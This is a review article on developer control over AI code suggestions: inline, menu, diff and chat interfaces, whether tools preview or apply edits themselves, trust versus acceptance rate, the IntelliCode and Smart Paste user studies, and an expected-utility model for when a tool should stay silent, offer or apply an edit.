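# Developer control over AI code suggestions: automatic edits, trust, and inline, menu and diff interfaces

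## How a suggestion reaches the code, and where the developer can intervene

AI coding assistants write or change source code for software developers. Many run inside the code editor, the program where developers write and test software, and use large language models, which generate text and code from the text they receive. Once an assistant has produced a possible change, it can show nothing, offer the change for review, or edit the file itself.

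Designers of these tools have to decide how visible a suggestion should be and whether the tool or the developer should apply it. Making a suggestion more conspicuous increases its discoverability (how likely a developer is to notice it) but also causes more disruption, taking attention and time from the developer's work. A tool that applies its own changes saves the developer a step, but the developer then has to find out what it changed.

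### Completions, code change suggestions and agents

A code completion adds new code at the cursor without changing existing code. A code change suggestion deletes or replaces existing code, or inserts code away from the cursor. They need different interfaces because a developer can judge a completion by reading the new text, but must compare a replacement with the code it would remove. Programmers do a lot of both writing and editing, and Murtaugh and Holland (2025), in *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions (preview)*, put editing existing code on a par with writing new lines. A coding agent carries out a multi-step task, editing files and running commands until it finishes. In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, agents can also call external services, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

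Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, compared 90 assistants, 58 commercial products and 32 academic prototypes. They date completion to 2021–2022, when GitHub Copilot set the pattern; chat to 2023–2024, after ChatGPT; and the move towards agents to 2024–2025. Their survey describes the tools along ten dimensions. Three cover the user interface (development environment, user actions and initiative), three cover input (input format, semantic context and personalization), two cover what the tool can do (autonomy and system actions), and two cover output (output format and explainability). Initiative, meaning whether the user or the system acts first, and output format bear most directly on visibility. Autonomy and system actions bear on who applies a change. Lau and Guo read documentation, watched demonstrations and tried selected tools but ran no user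 tests, so the survey doesn't establish which designs work. Henley (2025), in *The design space of AI coding tools*, reads the survey as a catalogue of trade-offs, including that proactive features "may erode a user's sense of control".

The survey stops in mid-2025, and agents have become much more widely used since. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026) reports, from the company's own data, that the AI code editor Cursor had 2.5 times as many Tab completion users as agent users in March 2025, and twice as many agent users as completion users a year later. Cursor also counts nearly three times as many AI edits per developer as in the first week of January 2026. In July GitHub (2026) announced a new layout for VS Code's Agents window, with code changes open beside the conversation. Completion is still in use, though, and in September 2026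 Microsoft presented a single Copilot model that handles both completions and edits elsewhere in the code. Research lags behind this shift. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 to 2024, and about 53 percent of them concerned GitHub Copilot, then mainly a completion tool with chat attached.

### One rename, from trigger to decision

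Take a short function that adds up prices. The variable `total` occurs in three places: where the function creates it, where it adds each price, and where it returns the result. The developer decides that `subtotal` is a better name and changes the first occurrence by hand. Until the other two follow, the program will not run properly. (Most editors have an ordinary rename command that would change all three at once, but the developer has to think of it before starting to type.)

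A developer's own edit can trigger a suggestion. IntelliCode, an older assistant in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor, tracks edits and looks for repetition, according to Microsoft's *AI assistance while you edit code*. In the user studies of IntelliCode that Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues report in *Towards More Effective AI-Assisted Programming*, a suggestion came only after the developer had made a similar change twice. For this rename, the developer would make two edits by hand and get help with the last. Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose another change and where to make it, need only one example. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot next edit suggestions* gives renaming a variable once as a standard case. Many interactions start without an edit to the code. In *How Developers Interact with AI*, Treude and Gerosa distinguish eleven types of interaction, with triggers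 that include a written comment, a keyboard shortcut, a question in a chat and a commit to the shared code.

Developers have fairly coarse control over when suggestions appear. According to the VS Code documentation, they can turn inline suggestions off for every language or just one, snooze them for a few minutes, or request one by command.

The model then predicts the developer's next edit. It can complete a line from the current code alone, but to predict a rename it also needs the developer's recent edits, which the tool supplies, as GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions* describes. It can get the location or the new text wrong, and *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model for each. That system found the right location 75.6 percent of the time and produced exactly the right edit 27.7 percent of the time, in under 250 milliseconds. A rename is presumably among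 the easier cases, but on these figures a suggestion in the right place may still have the wrong content. Chat avoids most of this guesswork because the developer states the change in words, but the developer has to stop working on the code to do so, as *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Developers influence the prediction only indirectly, by giving variables descriptive names, keeping related files open or stating what they want in a comment. VS Code also lets them choose a different model for completions if one is available.

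Many predictions never reach the screen. In the editors of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, only 31 percent of generated completions appear and developers accept 31 percent of those, according to de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. That works out at about one accepted completion for every ten generated. A completion is useless if the developer has typed something else by the time it arrives, and a filter may hold back others, such as code that would not compile. (These numbers are for completions at the cursor. Edits elsewhere in a file could well behave differently.)

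If the rename survives the filter, the tool has to show it somehow. Five forms are common.

| Form | What the developer sees | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Inline gray text | `subtotal` in faint letters in the code itself, with no natural place for the `total` it would replace | Presses Tab to make it real, or Escape to dismiss it |
| Lightbulb menu | An icon beside the line, and no code until a click | Opens the list and picks the change |
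| Diff view | `total` in red and `subtotal` in green, next to each other or one above the other | Compares the versions, then accepts or rejects |
| Popup | A similar comparison in a small window, which covers some of the surrounding code | Compares, then accepts or rejects |
| Chat panel | A conversation beside the code, with new code or edited files in the reply | Describes the change, then copies the code or reviews the edits |

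Real interfaces combine these forms. In the IntelliCode interface that Vaithilingam and colleagues started from, a lightbulb led to a menu, and choosing an item there opened a diff view. Their participants rarely knew that the menu held anything useful, which shows how much the choice of form matters for discoverability. Copilot's next edit suggestions put an arrow in the gutter, the narrow margin beside the code, and show the proposed change in the editor. A developer who finds that distracting can collapse the change so that only the arrow shows until they ask for more. GitHub Next says that completions stay out of the way because they appear at the cursor, while a tool that works across the whole file is harder to keep unobtrusive.

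The decision itself takes very little effort. With next edit suggestions, one press of Tab moves the cursor to the proposed edit and another accepts it, so the two remaining places take at most four key presses. Deciding on each place separately would help if one `total` further down were a different variable with the same name, which an assistant working from patterns could get wrong. Developers can also accept gray text one word or one line at a time. They can reject a suggestion by pressing Escape or continuing to type. De Moor and colleagues count only explicit cancellations (Escape, a mouse click or a cursor movement) in their cancel rate, because they consider these more likely to signal annoyance.

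### Who writes the change into the file

In the rename so far, the second and third `total` stayed as they were until the developer pressed Tab. This is preview first, where the code does not change until the developer accepts the suggestion. Under apply first, the tool changes the code and the developer then keeps or undoes the change. If the developer had asked an agent for the rename, in some VS Code sessions the agent would edit all three places, and VS Code would then highlight the changes and offer Keep and Undo. By then the new code is already on disk, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, so any test the developer runs will use it.

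Auto-accept is a setting that keeps applied changes without requiring the developer to approve each one. VS Code has had a version that keeps an agent's edits after a countdown, which the developer can stop.

In practice, the three modes differ in what happens when the developer does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or did not notice the suggestion. With preview first, the old name stays. Apply first puts the new name in the file but leaves a decision pending. Auto-accept also puts the new name in the file but leaves no decision pending, so the only remaining safeguard is a review that the developer has to remember to do.

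Agents add another point of control, the approval prompt, which is a request for permission before the agent takes an action. It can let developers go back to previewing changes before they are applied, in the cases that worry them. For example, VS Code users can list sensitive files, and the editor will show a diff and wait for approval before the agent saves an edit to any of them.

Whether a developer reviews a change before it is applied doesn't determine how visible the change is. A tool that previews a rename first can leave it unnoticed behind a lightbulb icon, while one that accepts the rename automatically can highlight the whole line. A tool may therefore do badly on one of these two design questions and well on the other, and if a study changes both at once, researchers can't tell which one affected the participants.

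Developers can still check or undo a suggestion after accepting it. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off checking it. At that stage, a developer can easily reverse a bad rename with the editor's undo command or version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Larger actions are harder to undo. VS Code can restore the files an agent has changed to an earlier checkpoint, but that does not reverse a command the agent has already run or a message it has sent to an outside service.

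### Trust, reliance and acceptance rate

Trust is an attitude, so companies that make these tools can't measure it just by counting how often developers press Tab. *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 paper on explainable AI, uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Reliance is observable behaviour, meaning whether a developer uses a suggestion. Acceptance rate measures the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept.

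A person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that equating trust with acceptance is too simplistic, since time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake also affect what people accept. They add that many developers use AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* that researchers commonly study trust in three ways: surveys, interviews or written answers, and acceptance rate. They used surveys and written answers, and left out acceptance rate because it records a behaviour.

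A developer who is offered a rename already knows what the right answer looks like and can check it at a glance, so accepting it takes hardly any trust. Baltes and colleagues report that some philosophers think trust requires the absence of monitoring. On that view, a developer who reads every diff isn't trusting the tool, however often they accept its suggestions. The most common definition in psychology allows for trust whether or not the person can monitor the other party.

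De Moor and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance rate correlates strongly with how productive developers feel. But the rate alone cannot show whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the tool is for the task at hand. An acceptance rate of 30 percent is compatible with too much trust, which leads people to misuse a tool, or too little, which leads them to neglect it, depending on how many of the suggestions were right. Under auto-accept the rate loses even its limited meaning, because every change counts as accepted whether or not anyone has read it.

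## Menus, inline text and diffs: what developers notice and understand

Developers can accept or reject only the suggestions they know about, and menus have often failed to make them aware of what is available. This problem predates AI assistants. Code editors have long offered automatic refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does (renaming a variable, for example), but developers mostly refactor by hand. For *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (2012), Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black sampled code changes from twelve developers on two open-source projects and found that the developers seldom used a tool to refactor. In the *refactoring paper retrospective survey*, an email questionnaire about the first version of that work, they put tool use at about 10 percent of the refactorings for which a tool was available.

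Developers themselves report a higher figure. When *Why We Refactor?* (2016) asked GitHub contributors about particular refactorings they had made, 95 of them (55 percent) had worked by hand, 66 had used the editor's tool and 13 had combined the two.

Poor visibility doesn't explain all of this. In *One Thousand and One Stories* (2021), a survey of refactoring habits, only 5.1 percent of participants were unaware of the rename command. Twenty-two developers complained that a tool had done a refactoring inaccurately, while five asked for the tools to be more visible, for example through a notification. But these counts probably understate the visibility problem, because developers who haven't noticed a tool can't complain about it.

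Vaithilingam and colleagues list six conditions, taken from earlier research, that must hold before a developer uses such a tool. The developer must realise that the code needs an edit, know that a tool for it exists, know that it applies here, expect it to be faster than typing, trust it to behave as intended, and be willing to turn away from the code to start it. A lightbulb menu helps with very little of this. With AI suggestions, its contents also change often as the models improve, so a developer who found nothing useful there last month knows little about what it offers today.

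### The IntelliCode experiments

Microsoft's usage data showed that developers had adopted IntelliCode's gray-text completions but rarely used the code changes it offered in the lightbulb menu. To find out whether showing these changes inline would help, Vaithilingam and colleagues at Harvard and Microsoft (2023) drew up about 50 designs, voted to keep 19, and tested those with 61 programmers in seven lab studies.

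Every participant had used Visual Studio for at least three years. Sessions took place by video call and lasted around 45 minutes, in which participants did small editing tasks, one for each design under test, and thought aloud as they worked. Some prototypes ran inside Visual Studio and others were mock-ups that a researcher operated behind the scenes. Nobody told the participants that the suggestion tool existed, because someone who expects a suggestion will look for it. (That precaution only protects the first task of a session. By the second, most people had seen the tool.)

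The first stage tested a single design for additions, inline gray text, with 12 participants. Each had to write a constructor, the routine that sets up a new object, and then extend it with two more properties. These edits added code to both the parameter list and the body, so the gray text had to appear in several places at once. Nine of the 12 used the inline suggestions for both tasks. Two missed them because they were looking at the keyboard as they typed, and one used the lightbulb menu, where Visual Studio offered the same changes.

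All 12 participants said they preferred the inline version, although three had seen it only in a preview after the tasks. One participant doubted that it saved more than a few seconds. Three said they would not be comfortable accepting a suggestion that was partly off the screen, and this concern came up again in later stages as the edits got longer.

### Replacing a null check

In the second stage the researchers turned to replacements on a single line. In their example, an `if` statement contains this condition:

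`obstacle != null && obstacle.IsValid`

It checks that an obstacle exists and is valid before the program does anything with it. IntelliCode proposes to replace the condition with a call to a helper function:

`ObjectNotNullAndValid(obstacle)`

The study's four designs display the same edit in different ways.

| Design | What the editor displays | What the developer can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Gray text | The new condition, in gray, where the old one stood | The old condition |
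| Strike-through | The old condition crossed out, with the new one in gray to its right | Nothing is missing |
| Side-by-side diff | The old condition in red, an arrow, then the new one in green | Nothing is missing |
| In-place diff | Red and green fragments on one line, around a single `obstacle` in ordinary black | Either version as a continuous piece of code |

Eight participants each tried the designs in a different order while making a repetitive change at several places in a file. All eight preferred the side-by-side diff. Five said they always wanted their existing code next to the proposal, partly because they didn't remember exactly what they had written. Five also said they already knew red and green from comparing versions of a file, so they didn't have to work out what the display meant.

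One participant shown gray text felt "kind of left to guess" what the new code would replace. People using a design like this worked around the problem by accepting the suggestion, pressing undo to see the original, and repeating this a few times until they understood the change. This defeats the purpose of a preview, because developers have to apply the edit to find out what it is.

Six of the eight participants also felt that the gray text and the in-place diff mangled their code, even though nothing in the file had changed yet. One said it felt as though the tool was "forcing it upon me". Nobody preferred the strike-through, which felt harsh and commanding and seemed to imply that their code was wrong. The strike-through shows both versions in full, as the side-by-side diff does, and differs mainly in drawing a line through the developer's own work, so the objection must have been largely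 about tone.

A second group of eight saw the same kind of suggestion on lines longer than 80 characters, where two versions won't fit side by side. Five preferred the new code below the old, in the order they would read it.

Ten of the 16 participants in this stage noticed and accepted the first inline suggestion they got, and five more noticed the second. Two knew that IntelliCode also kept these suggestions under the lightbulb, but neither remembered to look there. According to the paper, 53 of the 61 participants overall immediately noticed and accepted an inline suggestion, which seems slightly too high. Nine people did so in the first stage and ten in the second, so even if all 33 in the third stage had done the same, the total would be 52. The 53 presumably includes some people who needed a second suggestion. The main finding still clearly holds, because almost no one used the lightbulb.

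### Google's different answer on strike-through

*Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google tool that suggests corrections to code a developer has just pasted. The tool shows the suggestion within the code in italics, with insertions in gray, deletions struck through and a yellow tint over the whole line. Google's developers preferred this format in an internal study, but the paper gives no counts.

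The two results may not conflict much. A developer who pastes a block usually expects to fix it (in Google's logs, developers edited the pasted code after 72 percent of pastes), so seeing part of it crossed out feels less like criticism. The edits are also small, changing about 22 characters on average. This explanation is a guess, though. Eight people in the IntelliCode study may have happened to dislike something that most developers would tolerate.

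The two companies agree on the other forms. Google's designers gave up on the lightbulb because user studies of other AI features had confirmed that developers overlook it, and because it took four steps to get from the icon to an accepted change. The lightbulb led to a diff that opened in a new tab, which pulled developers away from the file. A window beneath the cursor could show complicated changes line by line but was too cumbersome for the small correction a typical paste needs. Ordinary gray text could not show deletions or replacements. Google also tried and dropped a version that changed the code before asking.

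Smart Paste also examines how long a suggestion stays on the screen, which the IntelliCode study didn't test. At first, suggestions vanished as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled them out of view, and users complained of dismissing them by accident. Google then kept each suggestion visible for at least two seconds unless the developer typed, and the acceptance rate rose by 30.4 percent. Many developers had evidently wanted suggestions that disappeared before they could accept them, so a low acceptance rate can result from display timing even when the edit and its presentation are good.

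### Edits that run over several lines

A ten-line diff takes up much more room than a one-line diff and pushes the developer's own code down the screen. Vaithilingam and colleagues needed four rounds and 33 participants for these longer edits.

In the first round, eight participants compared a diff in the code, two popup windows with different colours, and a hint bar, which marks the affected block and opens the diff on request. Five preferred the diff in the code, two the hint bar and one a popup. The popups were unpopular because they covered the code underneath, and whether a replacement is right often depends on what the program does next. Four participants said they needed to see every line before they could accept with confidence, and one wanted to know how the code would flow after the change. Participants also wanted red and green rather than the blue that one popup used.

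The hint bar kept long suggestions out of the way and was far more conspicuous than a lightbulb. But participants didn't want the extra step, and they pointed out that hiding the suggestion brought back the discoverability problem. Developers who see the bar know there is a suggestion but can't tell whether it is worth opening, and they will probably leave it closed if they are thinking about something else.

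Six more participants tried the diff on a refactoring of more than ten lines. One spent about ten seconds reading it before deciding. Five of the six would not want to scroll to see a whole suggestion, because they would have to remember part of the code while comparing it with the rest. Across both rounds, eight of the 14 participants worried that long suggestions would distract them in other situations.

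The researchers then stopped looking for one display that would suit every multi-line edit and picked a common special case. A developer copies a block of code that checks `obstacle`, pastes it elsewhere, and wants it to check `player` instead, so the same small replacement occurs on line after line. A diff would print the whole block twice to show a one-word replacement. For the new design, the researchers borrowed from the templates that Visual Studio already used for filling in standard pieces of code. It highlighted each place that would change and put a short explanation in a hint bar.

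Eleven participants compared the diff with two versions of this template view. Seven preferred the plain version, four the one that also previewed the new words in place, and none the diff. Six found the diff cluttered or overwhelming, five felt it duplicated code, and three said it gave them no new information.

This is consistent with the second stage, where everyone chose a diff. When every change in a block is the same, the developer can understand them all from one example and use the highlighting to check the rest. The null check has no such pattern, so a template would show the developer where the edit goes but would need a diff, or something like it, to show what the edit does. Even when the changes were all the same, the seven who preferred the plain version objected to the preview because it drew new words over the old ones, so they couldn't judge whether each change was valid.

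Leaving out code can make the extent of a change unclear. Four of the 11 participants were unsure how much code the change would affect, and one expected it to affect the whole function when it covered only the pasted block. The researchers added horizontal markers at the edges of the affected code and tested refined versions with a last group of eight.

### What happened when Microsoft released two designs

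Microsoft put the gray text for additions into Visual Studio 2022 and the side-by-side diff for single-line changes into an opt-in preview edition. The templates were still prototypes at the time of the paper.

After the gray-text release, the feature had 3.5 times as many regular users. This figure in the results section is a count of people, though the paper's introduction and co-author Henley's *Exploring 50 user interfaces for AI code suggestions* both describe it as a rise in usage. The number of users can grow faster or slower than the number of changes they accept. The paper mentions no control group for this release, so other things that drew developers to AI tools at the time may have contributed to the increase.

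A comparison between types of suggestion supports the same conclusion. Additions made up 25 percent of IntelliCode's code change suggestions but accounted for 60 percent of the usage once they appeared as gray text. Per suggestion, they were used roughly four and a half times as much as the other changes. Some of this difference must come from the edits themselves, because an addition is easier to judge than a replacement.

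The evidence for the diff is stronger. In a two-week A/B test with several thousand developers, Microsoft gave some users the new interface and others the old one. The new interface led to 176 percent more accepted changes and 29 percent more regular users. If regular users accounted for most of the accepted changes, each accepted about twice as many with the new interface, so the diff did more than attract new users. Novelty may have contributed to the increase over such a short period, and the count presumably included changes that developers accepted and then immediately undid.

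### Five principles and the evidence under them

The paper ends with five design principles. Suggestions should be glanceable, meaning developers can see them without looking for them. The display should put the existing code next to the proposed code. It should use elements that developers already know, such as red and green, because code editors are already cluttered. Developers should be able to see the whole suggestion and the surrounding code before they accept it. Finally, they should be able to snooze suggestions, which seven participants asked for.

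These principles conflict when an edit is long. Showing the whole edit makes it hard to take in at a glance, but shortening it means developers accept code they haven't seen. The template view avoids this problem only because its edits are so uniform. For long edits with a different change on each line, the study found no display that fully satisfied participants.

The results may not apply to developers beyond the 61 participants. Fifty-nine of them were men, and all had years of experience with one editor, which may be why familiar elements did so well. The groups were also small. All eight people in one group chose the side-by-side diff, but even if they had been a random sample of developers, the true share could be as low as 63 percent (the bottom of a 95 percent confidence interval). None of 11 people preferred the diff to the templates, but by the same calculation, about 28 percent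 of developers could.

A more serious gap for anyone interested in trust is that the researchers did not count how many wrong suggestions people caught. They measured whether people noticed suggestions, understood them and liked the display. Participants said that seeing old and new code together made them more confident about accepting, which is a problem if the tidy colours reassure them without helping them spot errors. The diff of the null check shows the name `ObjectNotNullAndValid` but not what the function does, so the suggestion would look the same if the function left out one of the two original checks.

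### The same ideas in Copilot

Copilot's next edit suggestions in Visual Studio include much of what participants liked. According to Microsoft's *Next edit suggestions available in Visual Studio* (2025), the file shows replaced code in red and new code in green. A hint bar shows which key to press. The gutter arrow still opens a small menu for people who prefer the mouse, but developers no longer have to open it to see the suggestion.

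Good presentation doesn't make a bad suggestion useful, and may make it more of a nuisance. In the comments under Microsoft's announcement, a developer called the suggestions "extremely annoying" because they were inaccurate for his project. A Microsoft employee replied that the team was working to make them less distracting as well as more accurate. This is only one complaint, but it matches the IntelliCode participants' worry about conspicuous suggestions at the wrong moment.

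Edits far from the cursor are harder to display, since the code they affect may be off the screen. VS Code (2026) shows an excerpt from one affected line, with the changes highlighted as in a diff, and the developer can then jump to the full edit or keep typing. This is similar to the hint bar that participants rejected, but it includes a sample of the change, which gives the developer some basis for deciding whether to look. Microsoft's testers still found frequent suggestions of this kind distracting, even when the prediction was roughly right, so rules for holding suggestions back are important.

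GitHub has also started to train the model behind its next edit suggestions to produce readable diffs. Another model grades each proposed edit on whether it is correct and how easy its diff is to read, so a correct edit with a confusing diff can score lower than one that developers can follow.

Some designers have moved suggestions away from the code. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, the assistant delivered its suggestions mainly through a chat panel. The researchers chose the panel to minimise context switching, the same reason Vaithilingam and colleagues gave for putting suggestions inline. Both choices can be right, because the field study's assistant offered things like a review of newly saved work, which needs more explanation than would fit between two lines of code.

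### Inline suggestions or chat

The strongest recent comparison of the two is *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22 developers in California who worked for SAP, a German software company. In two controlled sessions, they did coding, debugging, documentation, testing, summarising and brainstorming tasks. Half worked without Copilot in the first session. When participants had Copilot, they could use suggestions in the code, chat, or both.

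Of the 20 people whose choices the researchers could compare, 14 used in-code suggestions more than half the time. Participants also agreed more strongly that Copilot made them productive when rating in-code suggestions than when rating chat (an average of 4.33 against 3.8), and that it made them feel more satisfied (3.72 against 3.4). Those who had used both preferred in-code suggestions for small, simple changes, and chat for debugging and for questions that needed more context or an explanation.

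*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), the first paper on the same study, reports how long tasks took. Developers who used only in-code suggestions or only chat finished in a little over a third less time than developers without Copilot, after statistical adjustment for factors such as task type and number of interactions. The two did about equally well. When developers used both within one task, the time saving was no longer statistically significant, and they rated the workload about as high as without Copilot.

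Brandebusemeyer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose one type of interaction at the start of a task and avoid switching. As a rule of thumb, they recommend in-code suggestions for coding that needs little context, and chat when the task needs more context from the codebase or the developer wants an explanation.

The rule is sensible, but the timings are weak support for the part about switching. Participants chose whether to use one type or both, and the researchers observe that people mostly switched because the first type hadn't worked well. The tasks with both were therefore probably going badly already. The same problem applies to the finding that in-code suggestions saved time only up to about 13 per task and chat only up to about six prompts. Longer tasks will involve more suggestions and prompts whether or not these slow the work down.

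Chat alone raised the chance of completing a task, but the comparison was uneven because participants could not use in-code suggestions for the summarising and brainstorming tasks. The default model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and a better model could well change how the two types compare.

Developers also recorded their ordinary work between the sessions. For development tasks, they reported a higher mental load with AI than without it (4.72 against 4.14 on a seven-point scale) and no significant difference in productivity. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think the extra load more likely came from operating the tools and checking the output than from using AI for harder work, because these developers said they used AI mostly for routine tasks. One participant planned to turn off inline suggestions after the study.

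### Finding the features, and seeing them next to the code

In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at the University of Auckland use Copilot in VS Code to write, debug and refactor code. Inline suggestions had not solved the discoverability problem. Some students were confused about the difference between gray text, chat inside the editor and the separate chat panel, and several had trouble finding the panel. One said it was easy, but "only if you knew where it was and what it looked like".

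Kerr and colleagues also gave the students a questionnaire about how they approach technology. Those with less confidence in their own ability had more trouble finding the chat panel, and some needed a researcher's help, while the more confident mostly clicked around until they found it. The questionnaire comes from GenderMag, a method based on research linking such differences to gender. An interface that people have to explore could therefore look easier to use in a sample with 59 men out of 61 than it would among developers as a whole.

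Screen layout also caused trouble. Students ran out of space, found some buttons too small, and struggled to see their code and Copilot's output at the same time. Several wanted a clearer side-by-side layout, much as the IntelliCode participants had for a single line. When a chat request led to edits across many lines, some had trouble navigating the changes. Copilot's explanations appeared in the chat panel, away from the code, so students who wanted the reasoning behind a suggestion went back and forth between the two. The explanations were often long, and one student said that reading the explanation would take longer than doing the task unaided.

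In the IntelliCode study, people accepted changes in order to inspect them because the display hid their old code. Copilot's users also did this, because they could see what would change but not how it would affect the rest of the program. They accepted the edit, ran the tests and undid it if something broke. Students who were comfortable with risk treated this as normal. More cautious students worried about breaking code that worked, and some turned suggestions down or asked again rather than try them.

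The participants were students at one university, and the sessions took place in July and August 2025. But the gap they ran into still existed in October 2026, when Kerr and colleagues looked at the assistants available in VS Code and found none that explained a suggestion where it appeared or let the developer evaluate its effects before accepting it.

No study has compared all of these forms on the same tasks, so the ratings in this table are judgements from the evidence above.

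| Form | Discoverability | Disruption | Suitable edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline gray text | High, unless the developer is looking at the keyboard | Low for short additions | Additions that fit on the screen; no deletions or replacements |
| Lightbulb menu | Low | Low until the developer opens it, then several steps | Any size, if the developer already knows to look |
| Strike-through in the code | High | Disputed: harsh to IntelliCode participants, preferred at Google | Small replacements, especially in pasted code |
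| Single-line diff in the code | High | Low to moderate | One changed line, with the new code underneath if the line is long |
| Multi-line diff in the code | High | Rises with length, as it moves the surrounding code | A few lines, all visible without scrolling |
| Popup | High | High, because it covers nearby code | Larger rewrites that the developer can judge without the lines underneath |
| Hint bar | Moderate: the developer sees that a suggestion exists but not what it is | Low, plus one extra step | Edits too long to display in full |
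| Template view | High | Low | One small change repeated across a block |
| Chat panel | Mixed: some students needed help to find it | High, because attention leaves the code | Changes that need wide context or an explanation |

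## Whether to stay silent, offer or apply: the costs compared

Even the least disruptive display takes some of a developer's attention, and a wrong suggestion takes as much as a right one. Designers therefore need a rule for which edits are worth showing and which, if any, are safe enough to apply without asking. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) set out the approach that he and other researchers later applied to code suggestions. The system estimates how likely each outcome is, assigns it a value, and chooses the action with the highest average value, called expected utility.

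Four quantities are enough for a first comparison. Let p be the chance that a code edit is right, v the time a right edit saves, r the time it takes to read an offer, and w the time lost when a wrong edit goes into the file unseen. We assume for now that a developer who reads an offer catches every error.

| Action | If the edit is right | If the edit is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
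| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer | v − r | −r | pv − r |
| Apply | v | −w | pv − (1 − p)w |

Offering an edit is better than staying silent when pv − r is above zero, or p exceeds r/v. Offering and applying both deliver v if the edit is right, so the choice between them doesn't depend on v. Applying saves the reading time r on every edit but loses w on each wrong one, so it is better than offering when (1 − p)w is less than r, or p exceeds 1 − r/w.

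These thresholds can be far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right edit saves 30 seconds, reading an offer takes 5 seconds, and a wrong edit, if applied, takes 300 seconds to debug. Offering then beats silence when the edit has more than a 16.7 percent chance of being right, and applying beats offering only above 98.3 percent. The tool should offer the edit anywhere between those two values.

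The upper threshold is so high because applying an edit saves at most 5 seconds of reading, while each mistake wastes 300 seconds. For applying to be worthwhile, the tool must make at least 59 right edits for every wrong one. It also needs a very accurate estimate of p. At 99 percent, applying beats offering by 2 seconds per edit, but if the true figure is 95 percent, applying is 10 seconds worse.

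The next-edit system that produced exactly the right edit 27.7 percent of the time would clear the lower threshold here and miss the upper one by 70 points. (That is an average over all kinds of edit, and an edit can differ from the expected one and still be acceptable.)

The upper threshold depends heavily on w. If the compiler flags the mistake at once and the developer can fix it in 20 seconds, applying is better than offering when p is above 75 percent. If fixing a wrong edit takes no longer than reading an offer, applying is always at least as good as offering. If the error is in payment code and nobody finds it for a month, no realistic p would be high enough to justify applying the edit.

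The rule also assumes that the developer notices the offer, but developers have often missed offers in lightbulb menus. If half of all offers go unseen, the threshold for applying in this example falls from 98.3 to 94.4 percent, because a correct edit saves no time if it is offered but not noticed. Making the offer easier to see would usually be better than applying the edit.

### When review misses errors

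Developers catch only a share d of the wrong edits they read. An offer therefore has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − d) of letting through a wrong edit, which causes a loss of w, so the expected value of offering becomes pv − r − (1 − p)(1 − d)w. Applying beats offering when p exceeds 1 − r/(dw). Offering beats silence when p exceeds (r + (1 − d)w) / (v + (1 − d)w).

In the same invented example, if review catches half of the wrong edits, the threshold for applying drops from 98.3 to 96.7 percent and the threshold for offering rises from 16.7 to 86.1 percent. The next table gives the expected seconds saved per edit, with silence always at zero.

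| Chance the edit is right | Offer, all errors caught | Offer, half of errors caught | Apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −137 | −267 |
| 50% | 10 | −65 | −135 |
| 90% | 22 | 7 | −3 |
| 99% | 24.7 | 23.2 | 26.7 |

The threshold for applying is lower only because offering has become worse. Applying is worth exactly what it was before, so the lower threshold is not a point in favour of automatic edits. The larger effect is that silence becomes the right choice for most edits. Offering an edit with an even chance of being right was worthwhile when review was perfect, but now it loses more than a minute on average.

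If review is weaker still, and developers catch fewer than about 18 percent of wrong edits, the effort of reading suggestions outweighs the protection that review provides. The tool should then apply edits that are at least 90.9 percent likely to be right and not show the rest. Designers therefore need to measure d, the share of wrong edits that developers catch, to know whether asking the developer is the cautious option.

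### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz worked out his version for LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

He starts with a choice between acting and not acting, which has four possible outcomes because the user either wants the service or doesn't. The two choices are equally good when the probability that the user wants the service equals a threshold he calls p*. Rearranging his equations gives p* as the cost of acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of acting when the user wants the service. For a choice between applying a code edit and staying silent, the invented numbers give 300 / (300 + 30), which is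 the 90.9 percent above.

If the system can also ask the user, there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. Asking is the best choice between them because a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking is less useful than acting when the user does want the service.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and fall when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by not getting help. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

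Horvitz's probability, unlike the p used here for code, is the chance that the user wants the service, which may still get the appointment wrong. A code suggestion has to be both wanted and correct, because a developer can have good reasons not to want a correct rename at that moment.

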